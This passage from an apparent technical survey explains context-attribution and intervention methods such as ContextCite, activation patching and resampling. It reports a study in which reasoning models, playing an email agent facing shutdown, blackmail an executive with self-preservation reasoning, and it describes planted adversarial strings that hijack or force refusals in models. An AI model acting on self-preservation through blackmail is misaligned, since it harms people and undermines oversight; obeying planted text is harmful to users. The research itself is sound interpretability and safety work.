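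The effects don't always add up so neatly, and then ContextCite and leave-one-out give different scores. Take a question from HotpotQA, which asks for an artist who worked with the band King Crimson and also released a solo album in 2011. Suppose one sentence in the context reports the collaboration, another reports the album, and the model needs both. With invented logits:

| Sentences left in the context | Logit of the answer |
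|---|---|
| Both | 4 |
| Collaboration only | 0 |
| Album only | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |

Deleting either sentence from the full context lowers the logit by 4, so leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 4. These scores sum to 8, although deleting both sentences lowers the logit by only 4. Under random masks, the average logit is 2 when the collaboration sentence is present and 0 when it isn't, so ContextCite gives each sentence a score of about 2. Both results are correct. Leave-one-out compares the full context with the full context minus one sentence, while ContextCite averages over contexts in which about half of the other sentences are missing too. "Delete this sentence" therefore doesn't fully specify a counterfactual unless we also say what happens to the rest of the text.

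Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate such scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop measures how much the response depends on the k sources with the highest scores. For a query Q and a context C, it is

top-k drop = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the top k sources)

If deleting one method's top five sentences causes a larger drop than deleting another's, the first method has found more important sentences. The other measure, the linear datamodeling score, checks the scores of all the sources. The researcher draws new random masks and predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sources it keeps. If sentences A, B and C score 3, 1 and 0, the prediction is 3 for a context with A and C, and 1 for a context with B and C. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the response, so it is 1 if the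 predictions put all the masks in the right order.

ContextCite with 32 masks did at least as well as the alternatives in question-answering and summarisation tests on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out tries every sentence to find the one with the largest drop. ContextCite's predictions were less accurate when the sources were single words, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

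### Cheaper estimates

Thirty-two extra runs per response is still a lot for a product with many users. Liu and colleagues go back to leave-one-out and speed it up with several shortcuts, which they tested mainly on Llama 3.1 70B.

- **Caching.** A model's internal values for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. After deleting the fiftieth sentence, one can reuse the calculations for the first forty-nine. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster, with no loss of accuracy beyond rounding errors.
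- **Paragraphs before sentences.** The researcher deletes whole paragraphs first, then scores sentences only within the paragraphs that mattered most. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97.
- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes the probabilities of the large model's response. The sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.

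Combinations of these shortcuts ran more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out, making it about 30 times faster to score a response than to generate it. The small-model result is convenient, but a little troubling for anyone who wants to know about one particular model. If a model a seventieth of the size gives nearly the same scores, the scores may mostly reflect which sentences contain the answer. The two models' scores should differ most where the large model could have answered from memory and the small one couldn't. In those cases, the small model's scores would probably overstate how much the large one relied on the text.

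Attention offers another shortcut. The attention-based method from the first chapter, called AT2, scores a source by adding up the attention that the response pays to it, with a learned coefficient θ for each attention head h:

score(s) = Σ θ(h) · attention(h, s)

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 examples, which required about 64,000 runs of the model. They only have to do this once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores were about as accurate as those from ContextCite with many masks. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand.

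Attention remains an imperfect guide. A weighted sum can't represent interactions, such as two sentences that matter only together. Attention also contributes to the model's whole prediction, not just the word it writes. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to text relevant to both, although only one appears in the response.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* presents a method with a guarantee on the size of its errors, which AttriBoT and AT2 lack. The method gives every token a deletion weight between 0 (present) and 1 (gone), and treats the log-probability of the response as a smooth function of these weights. It expands this function around the original prompt as a Taylor series, which is a sum of a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. A single backward pass, the standard way to compute gradients, gives the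 linear part for all tokens at once. The higher parts have too many coefficients to compute, so the method estimates them from random directions. It then deletes the tokens with the least certain estimates one by one to measure their effects exactly.

For an error of at most ε, the number of calls to the model grows as √log(1/ε) / ε, regardless of the prompt's length. The paper also proves that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the higher parts of the series shrink fast enough. The constants in the proof are also large. An error of 0.01 (in units set by the stability condition) with 99% confidence takes over 100,000 calls, so the guarantee saves no calls on shorter prompts. Proofs of this kind often overestimate the number of calls needed. In the paper's small experiment, eight random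 directions gave usable estimates for most of a 12-paragraph prompt to Llama-3.2-1B, and the coefficients did shrink over the four orders measured. But with only 12 paragraphs, deleting each in turn may well have been faster.

### Cutting, blanking and blocking

These methods differ in how they delete text. ContextCite cuts the text out and joins up what is left. This works with any model that outputs probabilities, but, as the previous chapter explained, it shifts the later text and can change its meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John, so the deletion not only removes a fact about Charlie but also adds a false claim about John. In their treatment of HotpotQA, deleting a document's last remaining sentence also deletes its title.

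A researcher can instead replace the sentence with a blank or a placeholder such as "[removed]". If the placeholder has the same number of tokens as the sentence, later text keeps its position, and a reader could guess that "he" refers to someone in the gap. But the placeholder also shows that something is missing, and the model may react to that, for example by declining to answer. The comparison is then between the passage and a visible gap, so the method is close to corruption.

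AT2 leaves the text in the prompt and blocks attention to it in every layer and head. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* shows that this is equivalent to deleting the tokens while the others keep their original position numbers. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so if no token can attend to the passage, every other token's vector is the same as if the passage weren't there. Blocking therefore avoids the shift in position, but "he" still ends up referring to John.

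The equivalence depends on blocking attention to the passage from all later tokens. If a researcher blocks only the response's attention to the passage, information from the passage can still reach the response through the question that follows it. That experiment measures a direct effect, in the sense of the previous chapter, and a small result wouldn't show that the model could have produced the response without the passage.

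### The case for deletion

The best argument for deletion is that absence is a natural default. Substitution requires someone to choose the replacement, and in the olanzapine experiment the result depended on which number the researchers chose. Deletion avoids that choice and also works for text with no obvious opposite. In one test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted an optimised string of characters in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave its highest score to an ordinary sentence in the article, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss this subject even without the planted string. It's hard to think of a replacement for that sentence, and researchers would have been unlikely to test one.

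Deletion is also good at finding planted text when the attack succeeds. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of the 91 cases where an optimised attack took control of Llama-3-8B.

Deletion is the right counterfactual for a developer deciding whether to supply a text. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues pruned contexts with ContextCite, the answers improved, as they did with the pruning described in the first chapter. This may seem odd, because pruning keeps the sentences that led to the original answer, even when that answer was wrong. Their explanation is that the model had sometimes found the right sentences but misread them because of irrelevant text nearby.

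In practice, however, another passage sometimes takes the place of the one removed. If a search tool always supplies ten pages, removing one makes room for the eleventh. The developer of such a tool should compare a page with its likely replacement, which is a substitution.

### What else the score includes

When we measure reliance by deleting a passage, we attribute every effect of its presence to the passage, including the effects of length and position from the previous chapter. A leaflet also indicates that the conversation is about medicine, and this alone could change the probability of the answer.

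One way to separate these effects is to add intermediate steps between the passage and nothing. Here are invented figures for an obscure drug that a model half remembers:

| In the context | Probability of the leaflet's dose |
|---|---|
| The leaflet | 0.80 |
| An equally long page about the drug, without the dose | 0.20 |
| An equally long page about gardening | 0.10 |
| Nothing | 0.16 |

The leave-one-out score is log(0.80/0.16), or 1.61. Going down the table, this is the sum of 1.39 from the dose, 0.69 from the topic, and −0.47 from the presence of a page of that length. Leave-one-out uses only the first and last rows. The other rows replace the leaflet with different text, so deletion alone can't show how much of the score comes from the dose.

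The response is a mixture too, and its score is the sum of the drops for all its tokens. In the previous chapter's example, the model added "according to the leaflet" to its dose only when it had the leaflet. If the probability of that phrase falls from 0.70 to 0.01, the phrase contributes 4.25 to the score, compared with 0.06 for the dose. The high total is accurate, but it doesn't show that the dose came from the leaflet.

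ContextCite can score one statement at a time. This helps here, but it creates another problem because ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the response in place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from the context, and deleting it there makes the first sentence less likely. Deleting it may not change the likelihood of the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first.

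### Tests that share the assumption

Top-k drops and linear datamodeling scores both measure how well a method predicts the results of deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say openly that they use deletions as the ground truth for both training and evaluating AT2. That is fine if the goal is to predict the results of deletions with little compute. But these tests can't show whether deletion is a good measure of reliance, though people sometimes read a high score as evidence that it is.

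Liu and colleagues report one comparison with an outside standard, the sentences that human annotators marked as important in HotpotQA. Their shortcuts gave a 300-fold speedup and lowered average precision by only about 10%. But the annotators marked the sentences a person would need to answer the question, and a model that already knew the answer might not have used them.

A method that perfectly predicts the effects of deletion will give the first chapter's leaflet a score of only 0.06 and do very well on both tests. The same is true of other passages that score near zero because the model remembers their content or another passage repeats it. A method that gave the leaflet a high score because the model would have followed a different figure, had the leaflet given one, would do worse on the tests.

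## Corrupting the passage or resampling it

Corruption tests whether damaging a passage's content makes the answer worse. In the first chapter's leaflet example, garbling the dose had a much larger effect than deleting the leaflet, partly because the model often declined to answer from a damaged page.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested four ways of damaging text on five language models: deleting words, replacing them with function words, shuffling the letters inside words, and inserting irrelevant sentences. They left the answer intact wherever it appeared in the text. Deleting and replacing words reduced accuracy most, shuffling letters reduced it less, and inserting irrelevant sentences reduced it least.

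Garg and Beck were mainly interested in answers that stayed correct after they corrupted the context. They trained small models on error-free number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, and then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. The models often still continued the sequence correctly. One got about half its answers right with 40% of the numbers corrupted, and extra training on moderately corrupted sequences raised that to 90%. To see where the repair happened, Garg and Beck copied internal values from a run on the intact sequence into a run on the corrupted one. In the first layer, copying had about 20 times more effect at the corrupted positions than at the others. By the fourth or fifth layer, copying had more effect at the other positions.

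So even if the answer stays the same when someone garbles one number, the model may still use that number in an intact sequence. It may be able to get the answer another way when the number is garbled.

### Damage inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's internals can leave the text alone and damage the model's activations. Interpretability researchers call this ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare the usual versions:

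| Method | What replaces the internal value |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | The value's average over many texts |
| Noise | The value the model computes after random noise distorts the input vectors |
| Resample ablation | The value from a run on a different text |

Zero is an odd choice because it has no special meaning for most parts of a model. Mueller makes an exception for units that are normally at zero. The mean is somewhat better, since it removes whatever is specific to the current text. But *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument that zeros and means both take a model too far from any state it could really be in. Resample ablation at least uses a value that the model has computed for some real text. (Despite its name, it is closer to substitution than to resampling as defined in the first chapter, because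 the model doesn't write anything again.)

Resample ablation also lets the researcher choose which information to change. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Substituting values from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, and substituting values from an Italian version changes the language instead. Zeroing the same values would remove both kinds of information.

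### Breaking a good run and repairing a bad one

There are two ways to combine an intact run with a damaged one. Noising starts with the intact run and damages one part to see whether this breaks the answer. Denoising starts with the damaged run and restores one part to see whether this brings the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two methods can pick out entirely different parts.

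The same is true of text. Suppose that two sentences bear on an answer:

| | Corrupt one sentence, keep the other intact | Restore one sentence, leave the other corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both sentences | Answer lost | Answer still missing |
| Either sentence is enough | Answer stays | Answer returns |

Noising finds both sentences in the first case and neither in the second. Denoising does the reverse. In the first chapter's terms, noising tests whether a sentence is necessary when everything else is intact, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient when everything else is damaged. A researcher who runs only one of them can't conclude that a sentence "doesn't matter", because the other might detect it.

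Denoising can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Damaging either word, the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. But restoring the neuron alone repairs it, because the restored value comes from a run in which the words and the head were intact. Similarly, if someone corrupts a whole chain of thought and then restores only its last line, "so the maximum is 40 mg", the answer will probably return, but we learn little about how the model arrived at that line.

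The result also depends on how the prompt is damaged. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) either added heavy random noise to the vectors for the key words or swapped those words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They then restored one part of the model at a time. With noise, GPT-2 XL's recall of facts seemed to depend heavily on layers around the sixteenth, but the peak at those layers hardly stood out when they swapped words instead. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words.

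They found a likely reason in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the smaller GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and in intact sentences they put 0.58 of their attention on it. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", these heads switched to "John", which was now the right answer. When the researchers added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name-copying heads repaired the output fully after a swap, but only about half after noise. The noise apparently removed information and also disrupted the process that uses it.

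Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and for some arithmetic tasks swaps gave the sharper peaks. Still, they recommend swaps wherever possible. Noise is also hard to calibrate. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise, the model can still recover the correct answer.

### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

A model rarely or never sees garbled leaflets and noisy word vectors in training, so the effect of corruption may partly reflect how unfamiliar the input is. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, discuss a common version of this objection, that we can't tell whether a model did worse because it lost information or because the input was strange. They found this version inadequate because, for a given trained model, replacing the words certainly changed the prediction.

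Their own argument is about what people take an importance score to mean. People expect it to reflect what the model learned from its training data. Now suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, and scores each word by comparing it with a placeholder token, MASK:

importance(word) = f(word) − f(MASK)

The training data never included MASK, so the value of f(MASK) depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the model's random initial weights. Every word's score depends on these factors too, so the same word could get different scores from two equally accurate models.

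Hase and colleagues then removed random words from inputs in five ways and used the drop in accuracy as a sign of how strange the altered inputs were to the model. Blocking attention to the words or replacing them with MASK lowered accuracy the least. Replacing their vectors with zeros lowered it by up to 10 points more than MASK did on one set of film reviews. Filling the gaps with words to which another model gave a high probability often lowered it by over 10 points more than the best method did, but I would not read that drop as a sign of strangeness.

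 Filling the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull" produces a perfectly ordinary sentence with a different meaning, and accuracy ought to fall.

To fix this, they trained models on damaged inputs as well as intact ones. Accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points on damaged inputs and fell by an average of 0.7 points on intact ones. The training also changed the importance scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, removing the most important words lowered confidence by an average of 73 points in an ordinary model and 48 in a retrained one. The ordinary model's unfamiliarity with damaged inputs may well explain part of the gap, but the retrained model may also use the words differently, so training another chatbot can't show whether an existing one used a leaflet.

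*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found an internal signal in language models that tracks how unexpected the latest token was. Changing this signal changes the model's entropy, which is higher the more evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In chat-trained models, entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had written itself than on other text. Five large models answered the same questions, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. An edit could therefore lower the probability of the original answer just by being unexpected, regardless of its content.

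This can happen even if the model can't report the edit. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four reasoning models that someone might have altered their reasoning and asked whether anyone had. The models did only slightly better than chance, and often no better, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. G. and Lindsey found that models use a different mechanism to report such changes than the one that produces the shift in entropy, so poor detection is compatible with the shift.

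Damage can also have too little effect on the answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains of thought from nine models, replaced a step with random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph, and had the model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, but the noise could more than triple the length of their reasoning, which a researcher who looked only at the answers would miss. Paraphrasing the reasoning, which should be harmless, made it shorter and less accurate.

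Copying real values between runs doesn't guarantee a realistic state either. Suppose a model's natural states for some category fill a disc of radius r, and measure coordinates from its centre. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and find that several popular methods produce unnatural states in practice. Often this is harmless, because later layers ignore the difference. But an unnatural state can also activate a pathway that ordinary text never uses, so that the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

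Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models to test ways of detecting them. Measuring the distance to the nearest natural state detected them poorly, and did worse than chance on a pronoun task. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, with nothing planted, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only with a method that searched for an effective intervention while avoiding the directions that normally carry the information. The check also misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range. On this evidence, ordinary patching looks fairly safe, but optimised searches look less safe.

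### What the model would otherwise have written

One way to avoid strange inputs is to compare a text with what the model would otherwise have written. *Thought Branches*, by Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan and colleagues, takes this approach. They argue that a single chain of thought is only one of many that a model could produce, and that a sentence's effect should be measured by going back to where it began and letting the model continue again.

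Their main test uses a story in which an AI system called Alex handles a company's email. Alex learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. They generated 100 continuations for each sentence, and another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

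The importance of a sentence Sᵢ is

importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(outcome | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ) ]

Here Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes in place of Sᵢ. The researchers count it as different if a measure of similarity in meaning falls below the median. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

D[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) · log [P(a) / Q(a)], summed over the outcomes a

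For example, suppose there are only two outcomes and blackmail has a probability of 0.80 with the original sentence. If a different sentence lowers that probability to 0.50, the importance is 0.22, and if it lowers it only to 0.78, the importance is about 0.001. The measure is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the original sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

One replacement may not get rid of an idea, because the model can simply bring it up again a few sentences later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar problem with edits to single steps that left the rest of the reasoning in place: the model could recover the answer from the other steps. *Thought Branches* turns the problem into a measurement called resilience:

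1. Resample from the sentence onward.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, add one to the count, move to that sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears. The count is the resilience score.

The researchers then define a stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance. It uses the same formula but only includes continuations in which the idea never comes back:

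importance++(Sᵢ) = D[ p(outcome | Tⱼ differs from Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ) ]

Every type of sentence looked about equally important on the first measure, but sentences that formed a plan stood out on the stricter one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter measure. With two outcomes and the probabilities above, those scores would correspond to a shift of two or three percentage points. Self-preservation statements also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

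A weakness of the stricter measure is that it selects continuations by what happens after the edit. If a continuation never mentions a plan to blackmail Kyle, the model very likely doesn't blackmail him in it, whatever the reason. Some of the high score for planning may come from this selection. The same selection would, if anything, exaggerate the effect of self-preservation statements, so their near-zero score is more convincing. It shows that *writing* about survival made little difference. The emails about the wipe were still in the prompt, and a motive could affect the model without appearing in its reasoning. The researchers call this a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

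### On-policy and off-policy edits

An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text itself at that point, and off-policy otherwise. To compare the two, the researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. They also ran a version of the story about whistleblowing. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning, or taken from a different chain of the same model's reasoning. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning.

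As the first chapter mentioned, only the resampled sentences had much effect on the final decision. The researchers also checked what happened in the text right after each insertion:

| What the model did next | Resampled sentence | Handwritten sentence | Sentence from the same model, other chain | Sentence from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail story: changed its plan | 67.4% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
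| Blackmail story: only acknowledged the sentence | 21.1% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| Blackmail story: carried on as before | 11.4% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| Whistleblowing story: changed its plan | 87.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| Whistleblowing story: only acknowledged the sentence | 5.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Whistleblowing story: carried on as before | 7.1% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 25.7% |

The differences here are much smaller than the differences in the final decisions. In the blackmail story, a handwritten sentence changed the plan 64.7% of the time and a resampled one 67.4%, so models evidently didn't ignore the handwritten sentences. They more likely changed plans briefly and later went back to the original one, which fits what von Recum and colleagues found about recovery.

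A sentence's plausibility is also hard to separate from its content. The handwritten sentences were generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." In one resampled case, the model wrote "However, that's speculative" right after speculating that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and this sentence made it turn to a different plan. The sentence was both likely in context and a good objection. In a further test, an automated agent with access to the model's token probabilities wrote insertions that still worked less well than resampled ones, so raw probability can't be the whole explanation.

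In mathematics the pattern partly reversed, so off-policy edits don't always understate the effect of reasoning. Handwritten sentences had no immediate effect 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones, and they changed the plan more often (64.7% against 55.1%). The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

### Hints and names

*Thought Branches* also looks at influences that a model doesn't mention. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the first sentence of that chain into a prompt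 without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the hinted reasoning. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model corrects itself, was also 30% less common in reasoning written with a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint influences many small choices and its influence remains in the text after the hint is removed. In the second chapter's terms, this is an indirect effect of the hint, because the reasoning changes while the prompt stays hint-free.

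This argument has a gap because the researchers chose chains that ended in the wrong answer, and a chain that leads to B will probably push the model towards B no matter why the model wrote it. A useful control would transplant reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If it had the same effect, the hint would be making such chains more common, not giving them any special influence. The transplants are also off-policy by the paper's own definition, since the text comes from a different context, yet they had large effects. This may be because a long, coherent piece of reasoning about the same question is much easier to continue than one stray sentence.

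In the last experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. A group's effect was the average change in the probability of "yes" from just before one of its sentences to just after it.

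For one résumé, noting that the question was only whether to interview raised the probability of "yes" by 4.9 points. For another, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99% of the time, so a simple correlation would have made it look like the most important sentence, but it had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

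Sentences that the model wrote at different rates for Black women and white men tended to have effects that matched the overall difference in decisions, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.25). A separate statistical analysis, which didn't use resampling, attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to differences in which sentences appeared, but its results were significant for only five of the eight résumés.

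### When there is nothing to resample

Resampling only tests alternatives that the model is likely to write. Suppose a model is given the 40 mg leaflet and writes "the leaflet gives 40 mg" 98% of the time. About two in a hundred continuations will say something else, probably something harmless such as a line about checking the units. The model will almost never write "the leaflet gives 60 mg", so resampling can't show whether the answer would follow the line if the line were wrong. To find out, an overseer needs an off-policy edit.

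*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a related case, in which a strong enough model evaluating a logical expression may reach the right answer when resampled from any step. No individual step then makes much difference, even if the model needed to write out some steps.

A retrieved document poses a more basic problem. The model didn't write the leaflet, so there is no answer to what it would otherwise have written there. A researcher can still choose a distribution q over alternative documents d′ and compare the real document d with the average:

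effect = p(Y | d) − Σ q(d′) · p(Y | d′)

One of the methods that Hase and colleagues tested does this for missing words, with a language model supplying q. For a document, q could also come from the search tool, by using the pages it would have returned next, or from a collection of similar documents. Here are invented results for the leaflet, where the probability of "40 mg" is 0.96 with the original:

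| Source of the alternatives | What they contain | Average probability of "40 mg" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next pages from the search tool | 80% give 40 mg, 20% give no dose | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| The model's guesses for the blanked-out dose | 90% are 40 mg, 10% are 60 mg | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Doses from other drugs' leaflets | 5% are 40 mg, 95% are other doses | 0.12 | 0.84 |

All three sets of alternatives are realistic documents, so the objection about strange inputs doesn't help to choose among them. The first fits the previous chapter's case of a search tool that replaces any page it drops. The second gives nearly the same result as deletion because the model fills the gap with the dose it already remembers, even though this set looks closest to resampling.

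## Substituting different content

The three sets of alternative leaflets gave different results because they contained different doses. Substitution avoids this problem because the researcher chooses one alternative in advance. On this view, a model relied on a passage if its answer changes to match the passage when the content is changed. If a researcher changes the dose in the leaflet from 40 mg to 60 mg, a model that relied on the leaflet should change its answer to 60 mg.

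The procedure has four steps:

1. Check that the model gives the original answer with the original passage.
2. Write a coherent version of the passage that says something else, and change as little as possible.
3. Before running the model, write down the answer that the new passage implies.
4. Run the model, and count a flip only if it gives that answer.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues give an early example in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took a passage that says the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War. A model relying on the passage was expected to answer "Taiwan". The model still answered "Germany", so this case doesn't count as a flip.

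### Counting only the predicted answer

The fourth step is the flip-to-target rule, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) use in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* to test steps in a chain of thought. They argue that worse answers after a step is damaged show that the step mattered, but not that the model used its particular content to reach the answer.

The leaflet shows the difference. Here are the invented probabilities from the first chapter again, with those of the other possible answers added:

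| In the context | "40 mg" | "60 mg" | Anything else, including no dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet with "40 mg" | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| No leaflet | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Leaflet with the number garbled | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Leaflet with "60 mg" | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

Garbling the number lowers the probability of "40 mg" by 0.41, but none of that probability shifts to "60 mg". Only the last edit shifts probability to the answer that the new text implies.

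The same idea works with probabilities instead of counts. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, compare the actual answer with one named alternative and ignore the rest:

score = p(40) / [p(40) + p(60)] before the edit − the same ratio after it

The 60 mg leaflet scores 0.90, while deletion and garbling both score below 0.01. The choice of alternative matters a lot. Jacovi and colleagues tested a classifier that labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. When they removed information about whether the sentences shared words, the score was 0.433 for "follows" against "neither", but only 0.006 for "follows" against "contradicts".

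A predicted flip can still happen for the wrong reason, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane add two controls. They insert the same material at a random place, which causes a similar disturbance where the content should be irrelevant. They also insert a name that comes from a different problem and plays no part in the current one. If the model simply repeated whatever they inserted, it would output that name.

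The rule can also be too strict. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. It answered 1975 with no document and 1976 with the correct document. When they changed the year in the document to 1987, it answered 1977, so the edit changed the answer but not to the target. Researchers should therefore report separately how often the model keeps the original answer, gives the target, and does neither.

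### Swapping values inside the model

An interchange intervention applies the same rule to a model's internal values. It is activation patching with a prediction. The researcher states what a value represents, replaces it with the corresponding value from another run, and works out what the output should be if the statement is right.

The Stanford AI Lab explains this with a small network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think that one of its internal values, L, holds the sum of the first two. We run the network on 4, 5, 6, where L should hold 9. Then we run it on 1, 3, 5, where L should hold 4, and replace that 4 with the 9 from the other run. If we are right, the output will be 9 + 5 = 14. Other guesses about L lead to other predictions:

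| What L holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

An output of 37 would show only that the swap disrupted something. A single output of 14, the predicted answer, would also be weak evidence, because the prediction has to hold for other inputs too.

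In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) gave a language model solved examples labelled "true" or "false", and in another run used "cat" and "dog" as the labels. They then copied the vector for the last token from a run that output "true" into a run that would have output "dog". If the vector held the answer in a form independent of the labels, the output should be "cat", which neither run would have produced on its own.

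In Gemma-7B, copying the vector at layers 1 to 17 usually left the answer as "dog". At layers 18 to 20, the model gave the predicted answer, "cat", at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings. From layer 21 on, it increasingly output "true", presumably because the vector by then contained the word itself. A researcher who counted every change of answer would have missed this difference between the middle and late layers, because "cat" and "true" would both have counted as changes.

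### Conflicts between context and memory

Longpre and colleagues automated substitution on a large scale. They selected questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. Their main measure was the memorization ratio:

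memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

They tested T5, a language model they had trained to answer questions with a retrieved passage. It rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. The ratio was about 30% on questions from its training data and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in training. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

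The ratio leaves out the many answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced names with harmless aliases, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", and the model still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Some of these answers were variants of a correct name that the strict scoring rejected, but others reflected real instability. Counting every changed answer as reliance would have included both.

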